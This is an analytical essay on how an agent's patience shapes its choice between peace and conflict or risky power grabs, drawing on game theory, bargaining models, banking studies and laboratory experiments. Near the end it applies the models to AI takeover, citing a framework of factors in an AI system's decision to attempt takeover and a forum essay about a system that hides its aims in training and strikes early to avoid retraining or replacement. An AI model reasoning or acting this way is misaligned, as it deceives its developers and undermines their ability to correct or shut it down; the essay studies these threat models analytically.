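Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, model the choice between settling and fighting over a limited number of periods and find that peace is more likely when war is very destructive and the sides discount the future heavily. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, extend the argument to an unlimited future. In their model, two groups in one country dispute land that contains oil, and each can use its labour to make guns or butter. Peace requires both groups' consent, so fighting is always one possible equilibrium,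 because a group that expects an attack gains nothing by offering to settle. Greater patience makes it more likely that fighting is the only equilibrium, even where both groups would be better off at peace. Settlement fails if even one group would gain by attacking while the other is prepared to settle.

### When victory is not final

These results depend on the assumption that the winner keeps the land forever, which Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge is "not innocuous." If the loser could fight again, war might raise later spending on arms and so lose its appeal. But victory need not come in a single battle. McBride and Skaperdas reached similar results in an earlier model (2007) in which a side drops out only after losing a series of small conflicts.

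The one-third threshold in the example depends on this assumption. If the winner had to keep spending 30 per period to hold down the loser, war would save 30 per period instead of 60, and the threshold would rise to one half. If the winner had to keep spending 60, war would save nothing, and rivals would have no reason to fight, however patient they were.

The effect of patience also depends on how long the damage lasts. McBride and Skaperdas assume that the prize recovers fully in the next period. Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, assume that the damage is permanent, so patience gives more weight to the losses from war as well as to the savings on arms. The rivals then fight if γ(eA + eB) > (1 − φ)Y. In the same example, the threshold for γ rises from one third to one half. If war permanently destroyed more than the 60 per period that the rivals together spend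 on arms, even completely patient rivals would settle.

The models also assume that the sides cannot make an enforceable agreement to disarm. Suppose that two rivals disarm and share the prize of 100 equally each period. One of them could secretly spend 30 on arms and seize the whole prize, getting 70 now instead of 50. If the victim could never recover, the attacker would also get 100 instead of 50 in every later period, so it would gain by attacking at any discount factor γ. But if the victim could rearm and return both sides to an armed peace worth 20 each per period, the attacker would gain only if γ were below 0.4, and more patient rivals would keep the agreement. Patience can therefore make conflict less likely when the loser can still punish the winner. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) reports a similar effect in repeated-game experiments, where people acted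 less opportunistically when they expected to deal with each other for longer.

McBride and Skaperdas accept this. They argue that rivals often lack the trust or the institutions that would make disarmament last, but also expect rivals who value the future to have more reason to build such institutions. Patience might then encourage war where these institutions are missing and also encourage rivals to build them. We cannot use the model of war and settlement to determine which effect would be stronger, because it leaves out the creation of institutions.

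Trade gives rivals another reason to keep the peace. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, war ends trade between two countries, so peace can be stable even when war would reduce spending on arms. If the gains from trade are large enough and the countries are similar in size, they may not arm at all. If war is only moderately destructive and the countries produce similar goods, peace may be stable only between countries of unequal size. Evenly matched rivals tend to spend more on arms, so they have more to save by fighting.

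### An experiment with 72 students

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at UCLA, using the same prize of 100, arms costs of 30 each and destruction of 30. In each match, a computer paired two students, who each chose "split" or "flip". If both chose "split", each received 20 points (half the prize minus the cost of arms) in that round and in any later round. If either chose "flip", a random draw with even odds decided the winner, who received 40 points in that round and 100 in any later round. The loser lost 30 points in that round and got nothing afterwards.

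The students made one choice per match, knowing the probability that the match would continue after each round. This probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75 and served as the discount factor. The threshold was one third, so the model predicted that students would choose to split at 0 and to flip at 0.5 and 0.75.

| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs in which both split |
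|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students chose conflict more than twice as often when the match could continue. Few pairs settled in those matches, because either student could force a conflict. Individually, 39 of the 72 students chose conflict more often at both a 0.5 and a 0.75 chance of continuing than when the match could not continue.

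A longer expected match gave the students more to lose as well as more to win. At a continuation probability of 0, a settlement was worth 20 points to each student and a victory was worth 40. At 0.75, a settlement was worth an expected 80 points and a victory 340. Most students took the gamble at 0.75 despite a 50% chance of losing 30 points and getting nothing more from the match.

The rise largely stopped after 0.5. The overall difference between 63 and 66 percent could easily be due to chance. In the session where the continuation probability only increased, the share of flips rose from 51 percent at 0.5 to 73 percent at 0.75, but in the other two sessions it fell slightly. Both values are above the model's threshold, so the model predicts no further rise, but it also predicts that everyone will flip at both. At 0.75, students still chose to split about a third of the time, although conflict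 was worth almost twice as much on average. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that risk aversion or a concern for equal payments may explain such choices. Some students may also have misunderstood the game.

The experiment is weaker evidence about patience as a preference. Students earned roughly $30 in a session of about 75 minutes, so nobody had to wait long for a reward. Raising or lowering the continuation probability changed how many rounds a student could expect to play, which is more like changing an agent's lifespan than its preferences.

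Students who lost a conflict also did not lose everything. Every student had a starting balance of 240 points to prevent bankruptcy, and the loser went on to the next match with a new partner, whereas a ruler who loses a war may not get another chance. The rules also made every victory final and gave students no way to stop paying for arms while keeping the peace. The experiment therefore tested whether people would risk conflict under the model's assumptions, but not how often real rivals face such conditions.

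Smith and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which 108 students at George Mason University chose how many units of arms to buy, then whether to fight. Students chose to fight 72.4 percent of the time when fighting destroyed a fixed 10 out of a prize of 100, but only 37.5 percent of the time when it destroyed 10 for every unit of arms the pair had bought. In the second case, students bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 of the prize. This greater damage may explain much of the difference.

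The continuation probability was always 0.75, so this experiment did not retest the effect of patience. But it suggests a limit to that effect. If patient rivals buy more arms and those arms make war more destructive, patience will also discourage fighting to some extent.

### Preventive war by a declining side

A side that expects to grow weaker may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) uses a model that James Fearon proposed in 1995 to examine how preventive war depends on how much the future matters to each side.

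A rising side and a declining side divide a resource worth 1 in every period. The rising side makes an offer, and the declining side either accepts it or fights. War causes each side a one-time loss of c, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising side's chance of winning is q1 now and a higher q2 from the next period on.

The best offer that the rising side can make now is the whole resource. From the next period on, it will offer only just enough to prevent a war that the declining side is now less likely to win. The declining side therefore compares two values:

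Fighting now = (1 − q1)/(1 − γ) − c

Accepting the best offer = 1 + γ[(1 − q2)/(1 − γ) − c].

Fighting now is worth more when

γq2 − q1 > c(1 − γ)².

The rising side might promise to remain generous, but it faces a commitment problem because nothing would bind it to that promise once it was stronger. The war also depends on a limit on compensation. McBride and Skaperdas point out that the two sides would not have to fight if one could borrow enough to pay the other more than one period's resource. Their own model needs neither this limit nor a decline, because in it the reason for war is the saving on arms.

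In the model Tingley used, patience can cause a war only if one side is declining. If q1 equals q2, there is no decline and the left side of the condition is never positive, so the condition cannot hold at any γ below 1. When there is a decline, patience makes war more attractive because the declining side gives more weight to the poor offers it will receive later. As γ approaches 1, almost any lasting decline is enough to meet the condition.

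Tingley set q1 at 0.3, q2 at 0.7 and the cost of war at 0.2, which puts the threshold at γ = 0.5. Half of the 72 students played with a continuation probability of 0.3 and half with 0.7. At 0.3, accepting the best offer was worth about 1.07 to the declining side, and fighting was worth 0.8. At 0.7, accepting was worth 1.56 and fighting about 2.13.

The students played against each of the others in their session and then repeated the whole series. In the first series, they rejected 55 percent of opening offers when the probability of another round was 0.3 and 54 percent when it was 0.7. In the second series, they rejected 51 percent at the lower probability and 63 percent at the higher one, which is weak evidence by itself (one-sided p = 0.08). The difference in the second series was clearer when the rising side offered at least 0.7 of the resource. Students rejected 35 percent of these generous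 offers at the lower probability and 61 percent at the higher one.

Looking at generous offers is reasonable because the model implies that, at a continuation probability of 0.3, the declining side needs at least 0.73 to accept. The average offer at that probability was only 0.63 even in the second series, so many rejections may have been responses to poor offers. At a continuation probability of 0.7, offers were higher on average, but students still rejected more of them than at 0.3.

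Tingley thinks the effect grew because the students came to understand the game. To check this, he had a game theory class play the version with a continuation probability of 0.7, some students before a lecture on repeated games and others after it. Those who played after the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject the opening offer, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −5 to 25 points, so the test does little to confirm his explanation, though it remains plausible.

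Later experiments give clearer evidence that the commitment problem increases conflict than that patience does. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory, and that private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023), in *Preventive wars*, used a game with two stages of bargaining and found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising side could commit itself. Repeated interaction and communication also made preventive war less likely. The finding on repeated interaction is the closest to a contrary result, though it may not contradict Tingley. In his experiment, a longer match gave the winner more rounds to benefit from its victory, and the students then faced new, anonymous opponents. They therefore lacked a reason for restraint that rivals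 have when they can respond to each other's past behaviour.

A rising side may also be able to reassure its rival by limiting its power. Chadefaux notes in *Bargaining over power* (2011) that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes for this purpose. When such limits are possible, a patient rising side has good reason to accept them, because a war would put its long future at risk.

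### Harder bargaining over lasting deals

Patience can also prolong disputes that never become wars. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, considers two states that would both gain from an agreement but prefer different terms. In a trade negotiation, for example, one might want a concession that the other would rather not make. Each can wait for the other to give in, but neither gets the benefits of cooperation until they agree. Once they do, each is tempted to cheat for short-term gain.

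Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats will lose the benefits of later cooperation. Very impatient states may have no reason to negotiate seriously, since they would expect any agreement to collapse. But patience also makes better terms more valuable, because the states will live with them for a long time, and it makes each delay matter less. Both states therefore hold out longer.

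Fearon measures discounting by a rate r, which is close to 0 for a patient state. Suppose the states are dividing a total benefit of 1 per year, the two possible agreements differ by 0.2 per year for each state, and each loses 0.5 per year without an agreement. If they do not agree at once, his formula gives an expected delay of about 0.11/r years, which is about 1.1 years when r is 10 percent and 11 years when r is 1 percent. As r approaches 0, the expected delay grows without limit.

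The states discount the future a tenth as much and wait ten times as long, so they lose the same proportion of the agreement's value, and the longer delay is no worse by their own valuation. People who live through the dispute, or who discount the future more heavily than the negotiators, may consider it worse.

The model allows only two agreements, so the two sides cannot compromise. Fearon recognises that states can usually divide the benefits more finely, though making new proposals may hurt leaders politically at home. He argues that the model helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War, when both sides had reason to expect any agreement to matter for a long time.

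Patience makes the states in this model hold out longer for a lasting advantage, but waiting never puts them at risk of destruction. How long they hold out depends on the expected length of the agreement as well as the discount rate. When the benefits of cooperation will soon disappear, as they might in a joint effort to stabilise a currency, the states have less to gain from holding out, so they settle sooner.

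## The view that patience makes agents careful: having more to lose

The states in Fearon's bargaining model can hold out for years without risking their survival. But many bids for power do carry that risk, and a patient agent then has a long future to lose. The case for expecting patient agents to be careful is strongest for gambles where greater patience makes failure worse without changing the value of the prize.

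### A single temptation

Suppose an agent earns u in every period and gets one chance to take an extra b immediately. If it does, there is a probability q that this period is its last. It keeps b in either case, but if it ends, it loses u in every later period. Those later earnings are worth γu/(1 − γ) today, so the agent should refuse when

b < qγu/(1 − γ).

Let b = 5, q = 0.2 and u = 1. At γ = 0.9, the later earnings are worth 9, so a one-in-five chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.8. This is less than b, so the agent accepts. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 99 and the expected loss is 19.8, so it refuses. Rearranging the condition shows that the agent switches at γ = b/(b + qu), which here is 5/5.2, or about 0.96.

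Patience does not affect the left side of the condition, because b arrives at once, but the right side grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For a prize of 5, the highest chance of ending that the agent will accept falls from 56 percent at γ = 0.9 to 5 percent at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 percent at γ = 0.999. In the earlier example of the hub with three permanent states, where the prize lasted forever, the acceptable risk rose with patience.

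If the offer returns in every period, the agent still switches from accepting to refusing at γ = 5/5.2. An agent that always accepts gets 6 per period and survives each period with a probability of 0.8, so this policy is worth 6/(1 − 0.8γ). At γ = 0.9 that is about 21, compared with 10 for always refusing. At γ = 0.99 it is about 29, compared with 100.

Patience alone is not enough to make an agent refuse the risk, because an agent with poor prospects has little to lose. At γ = 0.99, a background hazard of 5 percent reduces the expected loss to about 3.2, and the agent accepts. It also accepts if it faces no hazard but earns only 0.2 per period, since the expected loss is then just under 4.

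### Cooperation in repeated games

The prospect of losing a partner's cooperation can restrain an agent in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and a smaller amount P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T, which is more than R, and the cooperator earns less than P. In a single game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

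Now suppose the game repeats and each player responds to any defection by defecting forever. A player who defects gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good when

T − R ≤ γ(R − P)/(1 − γ), which means γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the temptation model with b = T − R, u = R − P and guaranteed punishment.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) around this idea. In his computer tournaments, the most successful program was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod argued that selfish players can cooperate without any authority over them if they are likely enough to meet again. With his payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, nobody can gain by defecting against tit for tat if the next meeting counts at least two thirds as much as the current one. Under permanent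 retaliation, the threshold would be only one half, because a single defection ends cooperation for good. To encourage cooperation, Axelrod advised enlarging the shadow of the future, for example by making dealings more frequent or longer lasting.

Dal Bó tested the theory on 390 UCLA students. After each round, the roll of a four-sided die decided whether a pair continued, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the first version of the game, each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. In the second, each earned 75 and 45. A lone defector earned 100 in both. The formula gives thresholds of about 0.54 for the first version and 0.45 for the second.

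Once the students had played a few matches, they cooperated 9 percent of the time when there was no further round, 27 percent at a continuation probability of 0.5 and about 38 percent at 0.75. The two versions of the game also differed as the theory predicts. At a probability of 0.5, which lies between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second.

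Longer games might encourage cooperation for other reasons, so Dal Bó had some students play games with a fixed and known number of rounds. A fixed game of four rounds is as long as the average game with a continuation probability of 0.75. In the first round, 35 percent of students cooperated in the fixed games and 46 percent in the open-ended ones. In the fourth round, the figures were 11 and 35 percent. The students were therefore responding to the chance of further rounds, not just to the length of the game.

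Even so, most choices at 0.75, which is above both thresholds, were to defect. A long future permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too, whatever the discount factor. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each participant play between 23 and 77 repeated games. With experience, cooperation faded to low levels where the theory ruled it out, but even experienced players often failed to cooperate where the theory allowed it.

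McBride and Skaperdas used the same three continuation probabilities as Dal Bó but found the opposite effect, with students choosing conflict more often when the match could continue. The results differed because a defector in Dal Bó's game gained once and then faced a partner who could retaliate, whereas the winner of a fight in McBride and Skaperdas's game collected a larger income in every later round and the loser could do nothing about it. The repeated-game argument for restraint therefore applies much better to cheating and petty aggression than to a grab that leaves nobody able to respond.

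### Banks with valuable licences

A bank's licence lets it earn profits, after all its costs, for as long as it stays open. Economists call the present value of these profits the bank's franchise value or charter value. Deposit insurance tempts the bank's owners to make risky loans, because they keep the gains if the loans pay off, and the insurer repays the depositors if the bank fails. But if the bank fails, the owners also lose the licence and the future profits that come with it.

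Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that chooses in each period between a prudent asset and a gamble. The gamble has a lower total expected return but a higher one for the owners. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit it expects from one period of gambling is no larger than the probability of failure times the discounted franchise value. This is the same condition as for refusing the single temptation. They note that as γ approaches 1, the bank would never risk its whole future for a finite gain in one period.

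Competition for deposits can lead a bank to gamble even if its patience doesn't change. Suppose prudent loans return 8 percent, while risky loans return 14 percent with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise make the bank fail. If depositors receive 5 percent, a bank with 100 in deposits expects a profit of 3 from prudence and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 from the gamble, a difference of 4.2. At γ = 0.9, its future profits from prudence are worth 9 × 3 = 27, so a 0.2 chance of closure means an expected loss of 5.4, and the bank stays prudent. If competition pushes the deposit rate up to 7 percent, the prudent profit falls to 1, the extra profit from gambling rises to 4.6, and the expected loss from closure falls to 1.8. The bank now gambles, and would need a γ above about 0.96 to stay prudent.

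Regulators usually respond by requiring owners to put in more of their own capital, which they would lose if the bank failed. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits and the value of the licence. Hellmann and colleagues prove that for sufficiently patient banks the second effect is larger, so a stricter requirement makes gambling more attractive. In the example, if capital costs 12 percent, this happens once γ exceeds about 0.95. They propose adding a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects future profits directly.

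Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition in the United States had reduced charter values and so led banks to hold less capital and riskier assets. He found that risk rose as charter values fell, and argued that this helped explain the bank failures of the 1980s, which averaged almost 100 a year.

*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) provides the clearest supporting numbers. It followed more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994 and compared each company's franchise value at the start of a year with its risk that year, measured by how much its share price fluctuated. An extra percentage point of franchise value, relative to assets, went with about 3.6 percent less risk, or 2.9 percent less when each company was compared only with itself at other times. The companies with more to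 lose held more capital and spread their loans more widely, but they did not make fewer risky loans. Some of the link with share prices may be arithmetic, since a company whose shares are worth more relative to its debts will usually have smaller percentage swings in its share price, but this problem doesn't affect the findings on capital and diversification.

Later evidence is weaker. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 626 holding companies from 1986 to 2003. Charter value restrained risk in the early years, when it was low, but less so in later years, even though it had risen a good deal. They suggest that banks had so much capital by then that failure was already unlikely, so a more valuable licence gave them little reason to become safer. This fits the temptation model, in which a large future hardly matters if q is close to zero.

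De Nicolò's *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* reports the opposite of what the theory predicts. Among US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2023, those with higher franchise values later held less capital and had a higher risk of insolvency. Franchise value in this sample rose with banks' power over prices and with their benefits from government guarantees. A guarantee is worth more to a bank that takes more risk, so this part of a bank's value may encourage risk-taking. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024), written after the bank failures of 2023, still presents the fear of losing future profits as a possible check on risk.

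These studies compare banks whose futures are worth different amounts, but none measures how patient the owners are. They test whether having more to lose makes a bank careful, which seems to depend on where that value comes from and how close the bank is to failing.

### When a patient agent stops later

Quah and Strulovici prove a much more general result about an agent who receives a stream of gains and losses, possibly random, and can stop it at any time in exchange for a final payment. If that payment is never negative, the more patient of two agents, by the same ordering of patience as before, stops no earlier than the other, however events turn out.

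This depends on the agent being free to stop at any time. Such an agent carries on through losses only if it expects later gains to outweigh them, and a more patient agent gives those gains more weight. If the payoffs are −4 now and 5 in the next period, an agent with γ = 0.7 stops at once and one with γ = 0.9 carries on. If they are 5 now and −4 in the next period, both take the 5 and stop. The patient agent rejected the earlier project, which had a payoff of 1 followed by a loss of 1.05, only because it had to finish any project it started.

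The theorem can be applied to a bid for power if we treat holding back as carrying on and the attempt as stopping. It applies directly when the prize is a lump sum. For example, suppose two officials with different levels of patience each earn 1 a year and could at any time steal 20 and flee. Staying is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so only the less patient official steals. Replacing the 20 with a 50% chance of 40 would lead to the same choices, because the expected prize is still 20.

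The theorem also applies if the agent switches to another stream of income that does not depend on when it switches. Quah and Strulovici subtract the new stream from the old one, which leaves a stopping problem with a final payment of zero. Suppose an agent's present position pays 1 a year for three years and 3 a year afterwards, while a grab would give it an expected 2 a year from then on, allowing for the chance of ruin. Compared with grabbing now, holding back loses the agent 1 a year for three years and then gains it 1 a year. Holding back is worthwhile if 2γ³ is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.79. An agent with γ = 0.7 makes the grab at once, and one with γ = 0.9 never does.

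The theorem does not cover a grab that gives a lasting stream of rewards whose size depends on when the agent acts. Suppose an agent earns 3 this year if it holds back. Acting now would give it an expected 2 a year forever, but if it waits a year, its rivals will have strengthened their defences and it can expect only 1 a year from then on. Multiplying both values by 1 − γ shows that waiting is better when 3 − 2γ is greater than 2, so an agent with γ below 0.5 waits and a more patient agent, with γ above 0.5, acts now. The declining side in the model of preventive war is in much the same position.

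A negative final payment can also reverse the result, so that patience makes a ruler give up power sooner. *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (Quah and Strulovici, 2010) gives the example of a chore that gets worse the longer one puts it off. Similarly, suppose a ruler must pay a penalty on leaving office, which is 100 now and grows by 5 percent a year. After ten years it will be about 165. A patient ruler who discounts at 2 percent a year values that later penalty at 135 today and prefers to leave now, while an impatient one who discounts at 10 percent values it at 61 and stays.

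Some other exceptions depend on how an agent discounts. One agent may be more patient than another in every situation, but especially so when things go badly. In one of Quah and Strulovici's examples, such an agent turns down an investment that a less patient agent accepts, because it gives extra weight to the possible loss. An agent that knows it will become more patient later may also stop early, to keep its later self from taking on a project with distant rewards.

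The same theorem gives a reason to expect patient agents to take more of some risks. An agent might have one option with a known payoff and several with unknown payoffs, any of which it can try for as long as it likes. Quah and Strulovici show that if the unknown options are unrelated, a more patient agent experiments longer with each of them. A bad result reduces its earnings, but what it learns remains useful. The caution in the temptation model applies to losses an agent can't recover from, and a patient agent may be quite willing to take other risks.

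### Accumulating more and stopping later

If the agent can influence how events unfold, and not only decide when to stop, a more patient agent may stop sooner because it works faster. Quah and Strulovici describe a project with a modest opening phase, a very profitable middle and a ruinous end. The agent can go through the opening slowly for a small gain or twice as fast for a tiny loss. A very impatient agent chooses the small gain, while a more patient one hurries to the profitable phase and so reaches the point where it should stop earlier.

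This cannot happen in the class of models mentioned earlier, in which wellbeing always rises with one quantity, such as wealth, and the agent gets nothing when it stops. In these models, a more patient agent both accumulates more and stops later. Extra wealth brings benefits in later periods as well as now, so a more patient agent values it more and tries harder to gain it than a less patient agent with the same wealth. If the more patient agent's wealth ever fell back to the other's level, it would pull ahead again. It would also continue at some levels of wealth where the less patient agent would stop.

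Quah and Strulovici apply this to a firm whose owners can pay to improve its performance and can declare bankruptcy at any time. More patient owners invest more in the firm and declare bankruptcy later. In a model of economic growth, a more patient society has more capital at all times, even if production becomes more efficient as it expands.

Safe accumulation and caution can therefore increase together, and each can strengthen the other. Suppose the agent facing the single temptation can first pay 2 to raise its income from 1 to 1.1 in every later period. The increase is worth 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99, so only the more patient agent pays. Its expected loss from the gamble then grows from 19.8 to about 21.8, so its added power gives it more reason to refuse.

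The theorem has two restrictions that matter for power. In the model, the agent chooses how fast its wealth tends to grow, but not how much its wealth fluctuates by chance at any given level of wealth. The result therefore doesn't show whether patient agents prefer safer ways of getting rich. The conclusion can also fail if stopping brings a large enough prize. Quah and Strulovici describe a patient agent that puts in the effort to build up its position so that it qualifies for a prize at a certain date, then collects the prize and stops. A very impatient agent doesn't think the effort worthwhile and carries on for longer. A general who spends years winning the army's loyalty before a coup would fit the description of the patient agent.

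### How long the prize and the loss last

The argument from having more to lose is strongest when the prize is immediate or brief and the loss is permanent. Suppose the gamble in the first example pays 5 in each of several periods, as long as the agent survives the initial risk. With γ = 0.99, the agent still refuses if the payments last four periods but accepts if they last five. With γ = 0.999, it accepts only if they last at least 51. A more patient agent will turn down longer-lasting prizes, as long as those prizes eventually end and its ordinary income does not.

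For patience to make an agent careful, the loss must also be long-lasting. If a failed gamble took away only the agent's next ten periods of income, the expected loss would be about 1.9 at γ = 0.99 and could never exceed 2, so no amount of patience would make the agent refuse a gamble for a prize of 5. Similarly, a politician who can return after losing an election has less reason for caution than a ruler who would face execution.

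A bribe or a theft usually brings a brief gain, but the power won in a coup may last as long as the position the plotter risks. When the gain and the loss would last equally long, greater patience can increase the value the plotter places on both in the same proportion, leaving the decision unchanged.

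## The view that patience alone settles nothing: when the discount factor cancels out

A small model shows exactly when patience has no effect on the plotter's decision, and which changes to the stakes make patience matter again. The model is not from any of the papers above, but economists have published similar ones.

### A gamble with lasting stakes

An agent that holds back receives u in every period, forever. A risky grab succeeds with probability p, and the agent then receives w in every period, forever. If the grab fails, the agent receives nothing from then on. Holding back is worth u/(1 − γ) and the grab is worth pw/(1 − γ), so the agent should grab when

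pw > u.

The discount factor cancels out of the comparison. Suppose holding back yields u = 1 in every period, while a grab for power yields w = 3 in every period with probability p = 0.4 and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the grab is worth 12 and holding back is worth 10. At γ = 0.99, both values are ten times as large, at 120 and 100. Both agents therefore grab, and both would hold back if p fell below one third. Even if a failed grab gave the agent −k in every later period, the condition for grabbing would be pw − (1 − p)k > u, which still doesn't contain γ.

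The same cancellation occurs in a model of revolution in Acemoglu's *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026). A rich elite receives a share θ of national income. The poor citizens can revolt, and a revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction µ of the economy. This destruction lowers the payoff from revolt, as the chance of failure lowers the payoff from the gamble. After a revolt, the citizens keep everything that remains. They therefore compare a share 1 − θ of the old economy forever with a share 1 − µ of it forever, so they have reason to revolt when θ > µ, however patient they are. For example, if the rich receive 60 percent of income and a revolt would destroy half the economy, revolting would raise the citizens' income from 40 percent of the old total to 50 percent.

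Patience matters again once the elite can offer concessions. In Acemoglu's model, citizens can organise a revolt only in some periods, and the elite, which cannot commit to future transfers, makes them only in those periods. Suppose such periods occur one time in ten on average and the largest possible transfer is worth 20 percent of national income. When they could revolt, citizens with γ = 0.5 value the offer as highly as a steady 51 percent of income, and they accept it. At γ = 0.9 they value it at only about 44 percent, because they give more weight to the many periods without transfers, and they revolt. Citizens switch from accepting to revolting at a γ of about 0.56.

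Acemoglu then lets the citizens punish a broken promise by revolting at their next opportunity. This allows the elite to credibly promise some transfers in quiet periods too. In his formula, the amount they can promise rises with γ, because a patient elite has more to lose from a later revolt. Patience therefore makes lasting promises easier to believe, even though it makes occasional concessions less valuable.

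Patience can also be irrelevant when agents know that cooperation must end. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, model two agents who each choose, in every period, whether to enlarge a shared pie or their own slice of it. If the slices are equal, each contribution adds 1 to the pie, and each successful attempt to take more shifts a sixteenth of it, both agents stop contributing once the pie is larger than 7, whatever their discount factor. Taking becomes more attractive as the pie grows, so cooperation must end at some size. Agents who know that it will end at the next step have no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, until only immediate incentives are left. The result holds even if gain and loss last for different lengths of time, but only if an agent can always defend the slice it has, which a failed plotter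 usually can't.

### A long struggle or a single cost

Most attempts to seize power take time. Suppose the agent receives nothing during a struggle of d periods and, if it wins, receives w in every period after that. It should grab when

pγ^d w > u.

With d = 10, p = 0.3, w = 10 and u = 1, this holds only if γ is above about 0.90. The probability of winning that the agent requires falls from 93 percent at γ = 0.8 to 29 percent at γ = 0.9 and 11 percent at γ = 0.99. It cannot fall below u/w, or 10 percent, which is the probability required when the struggle takes no time. Greater patience lowers the required probability only by reducing the effect of delay, so it makes little difference to an agent that already discounts little over the length of the struggle.

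*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats time in a similar way. It lists five quantities that would affect an AI system's decision to attempt a takeover: the chance of success, the value of having taken over, the value of the best peaceful alternative, the system's aversion to a failed attempt, and its inhibitions about the means. A long enough time horizon is a separate prerequisite. A system that must fetch a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer. According to the essay, many takeover plans will probably need a fair amount of patience, but the usual argument that AI systems will have it is rather weak. Training a system to make money over the next year gives it a reason to care about that year, not about the whole future.

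An inhibition can act as a one-off cost. If the agent dislikes the means of a grab as much as losing c units once, it grabs only when

pw − u > (1 − γ)c.

With u = 1, w = 3 and p = 0.4, the grab is worth 2 more than holding back at γ = 0.9 and 20 more at γ = 0.99. An inhibition worth 5 units therefore stops only the less patient agent, much as a fixed aversion to interfering with a shutdown button did in the earlier example. If pw were less than u, no amount of patience would lead the agent to grab.

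The one-off temptation in the banking and theft examples is the reverse case, where the grab gives the agent something extra immediately but leaves it worse off on average afterwards.

### When holding back is dangerous

So far, an agent that holds back has been perfectly safe. Suppose instead that it faces a background hazard h in every period and that a successful grab removes the hazard but brings no other gain. Holding back is now worth u/(1 − γ(1 − h)), and success is worth u/(1 − γ). The agent should grab when

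p > (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

At a hazard of 5 percent, the agent needs a 69 percent chance of success at γ = 0.9, 17 percent at γ = 0.99 and 2 percent at γ = 0.999. An insecure agent may therefore accept very poor odds if it is patient enough, even if it wants nothing more than it already has. If it holds back, it will almost certainly lose what it has at some point in the long future it cares about.

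The very low figures depend on victory bringing complete safety. If victory only cut the hazard from 5 percent to 1 percent, the agent would need a 33 percent chance of winning at γ = 0.99, and however patient it was, it would never accept a chance below 20 percent. If victory left the hazard unchanged, the condition would again be pw > u. A usurper may well face more plots than a minister does. Suppose holding back is safe, while victory pays ten times as much but exposes the winner to a hazard of 5 percent per period. The agent then needs about a 15 percent chance of winning at γ = 0.9 and 60 percent at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 it would refuse even a grab that was certain to succeed.

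The agent may also have a safer way to protect itself. If it could spend a fifth of its income on guards who cut the hazard from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of success it needs at γ = 0.99 would rise from 17 to 40 percent.

Sandroni and Urgun (2017), in *When to Confront*, derive a motive of this kind from the danger two rivals pose to each other. Each period, the odds of winning a fight vary at random, both rivals see them, and either can attack. The loser loses more than the winner gains, so permanent peace would give the two a higher combined payoff. When neither side is stronger overall, more patient rivals attack sooner. For example, if victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth −2, their formula implies that a rival attacks once its odds reach about 59 percent at γ = 0.5 and 52 percent at γ = 0.9. At 52 percent the attacker loses more than 0.4 on average, but waiting would let the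 other side choose a better moment to attack. As γ approaches 1, the fight starts almost immediately.

In their result, greater patience makes the side that both rivals believe to be stronger attack later and the weaker side attack sooner. The result also assumes that either side's odds of winning can come close to certainty, which means that peace cannot last in any case. Rivals with good defences, whose odds never moved far from even, might have no reason to strike first.

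Writers on AI have described the security motive without a formula. The forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait* describes a system that hides its aims during training. Further training might change its goals, and its developers might replace it with a better model, a risk the essay calls a background "death rate". Such a system might therefore attempt a takeover earlier, and with less ability, than people expect.

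The essay also points out that the system might accept a small change to its goals. In the model, suppose a successor would achieve half of what the agent wants, while a failed grab would still leave nothing. At a hazard of 5 percent, an agent with γ = 0.999 then needs a 51 percent chance of success to justify a grab, up from 2 percent.

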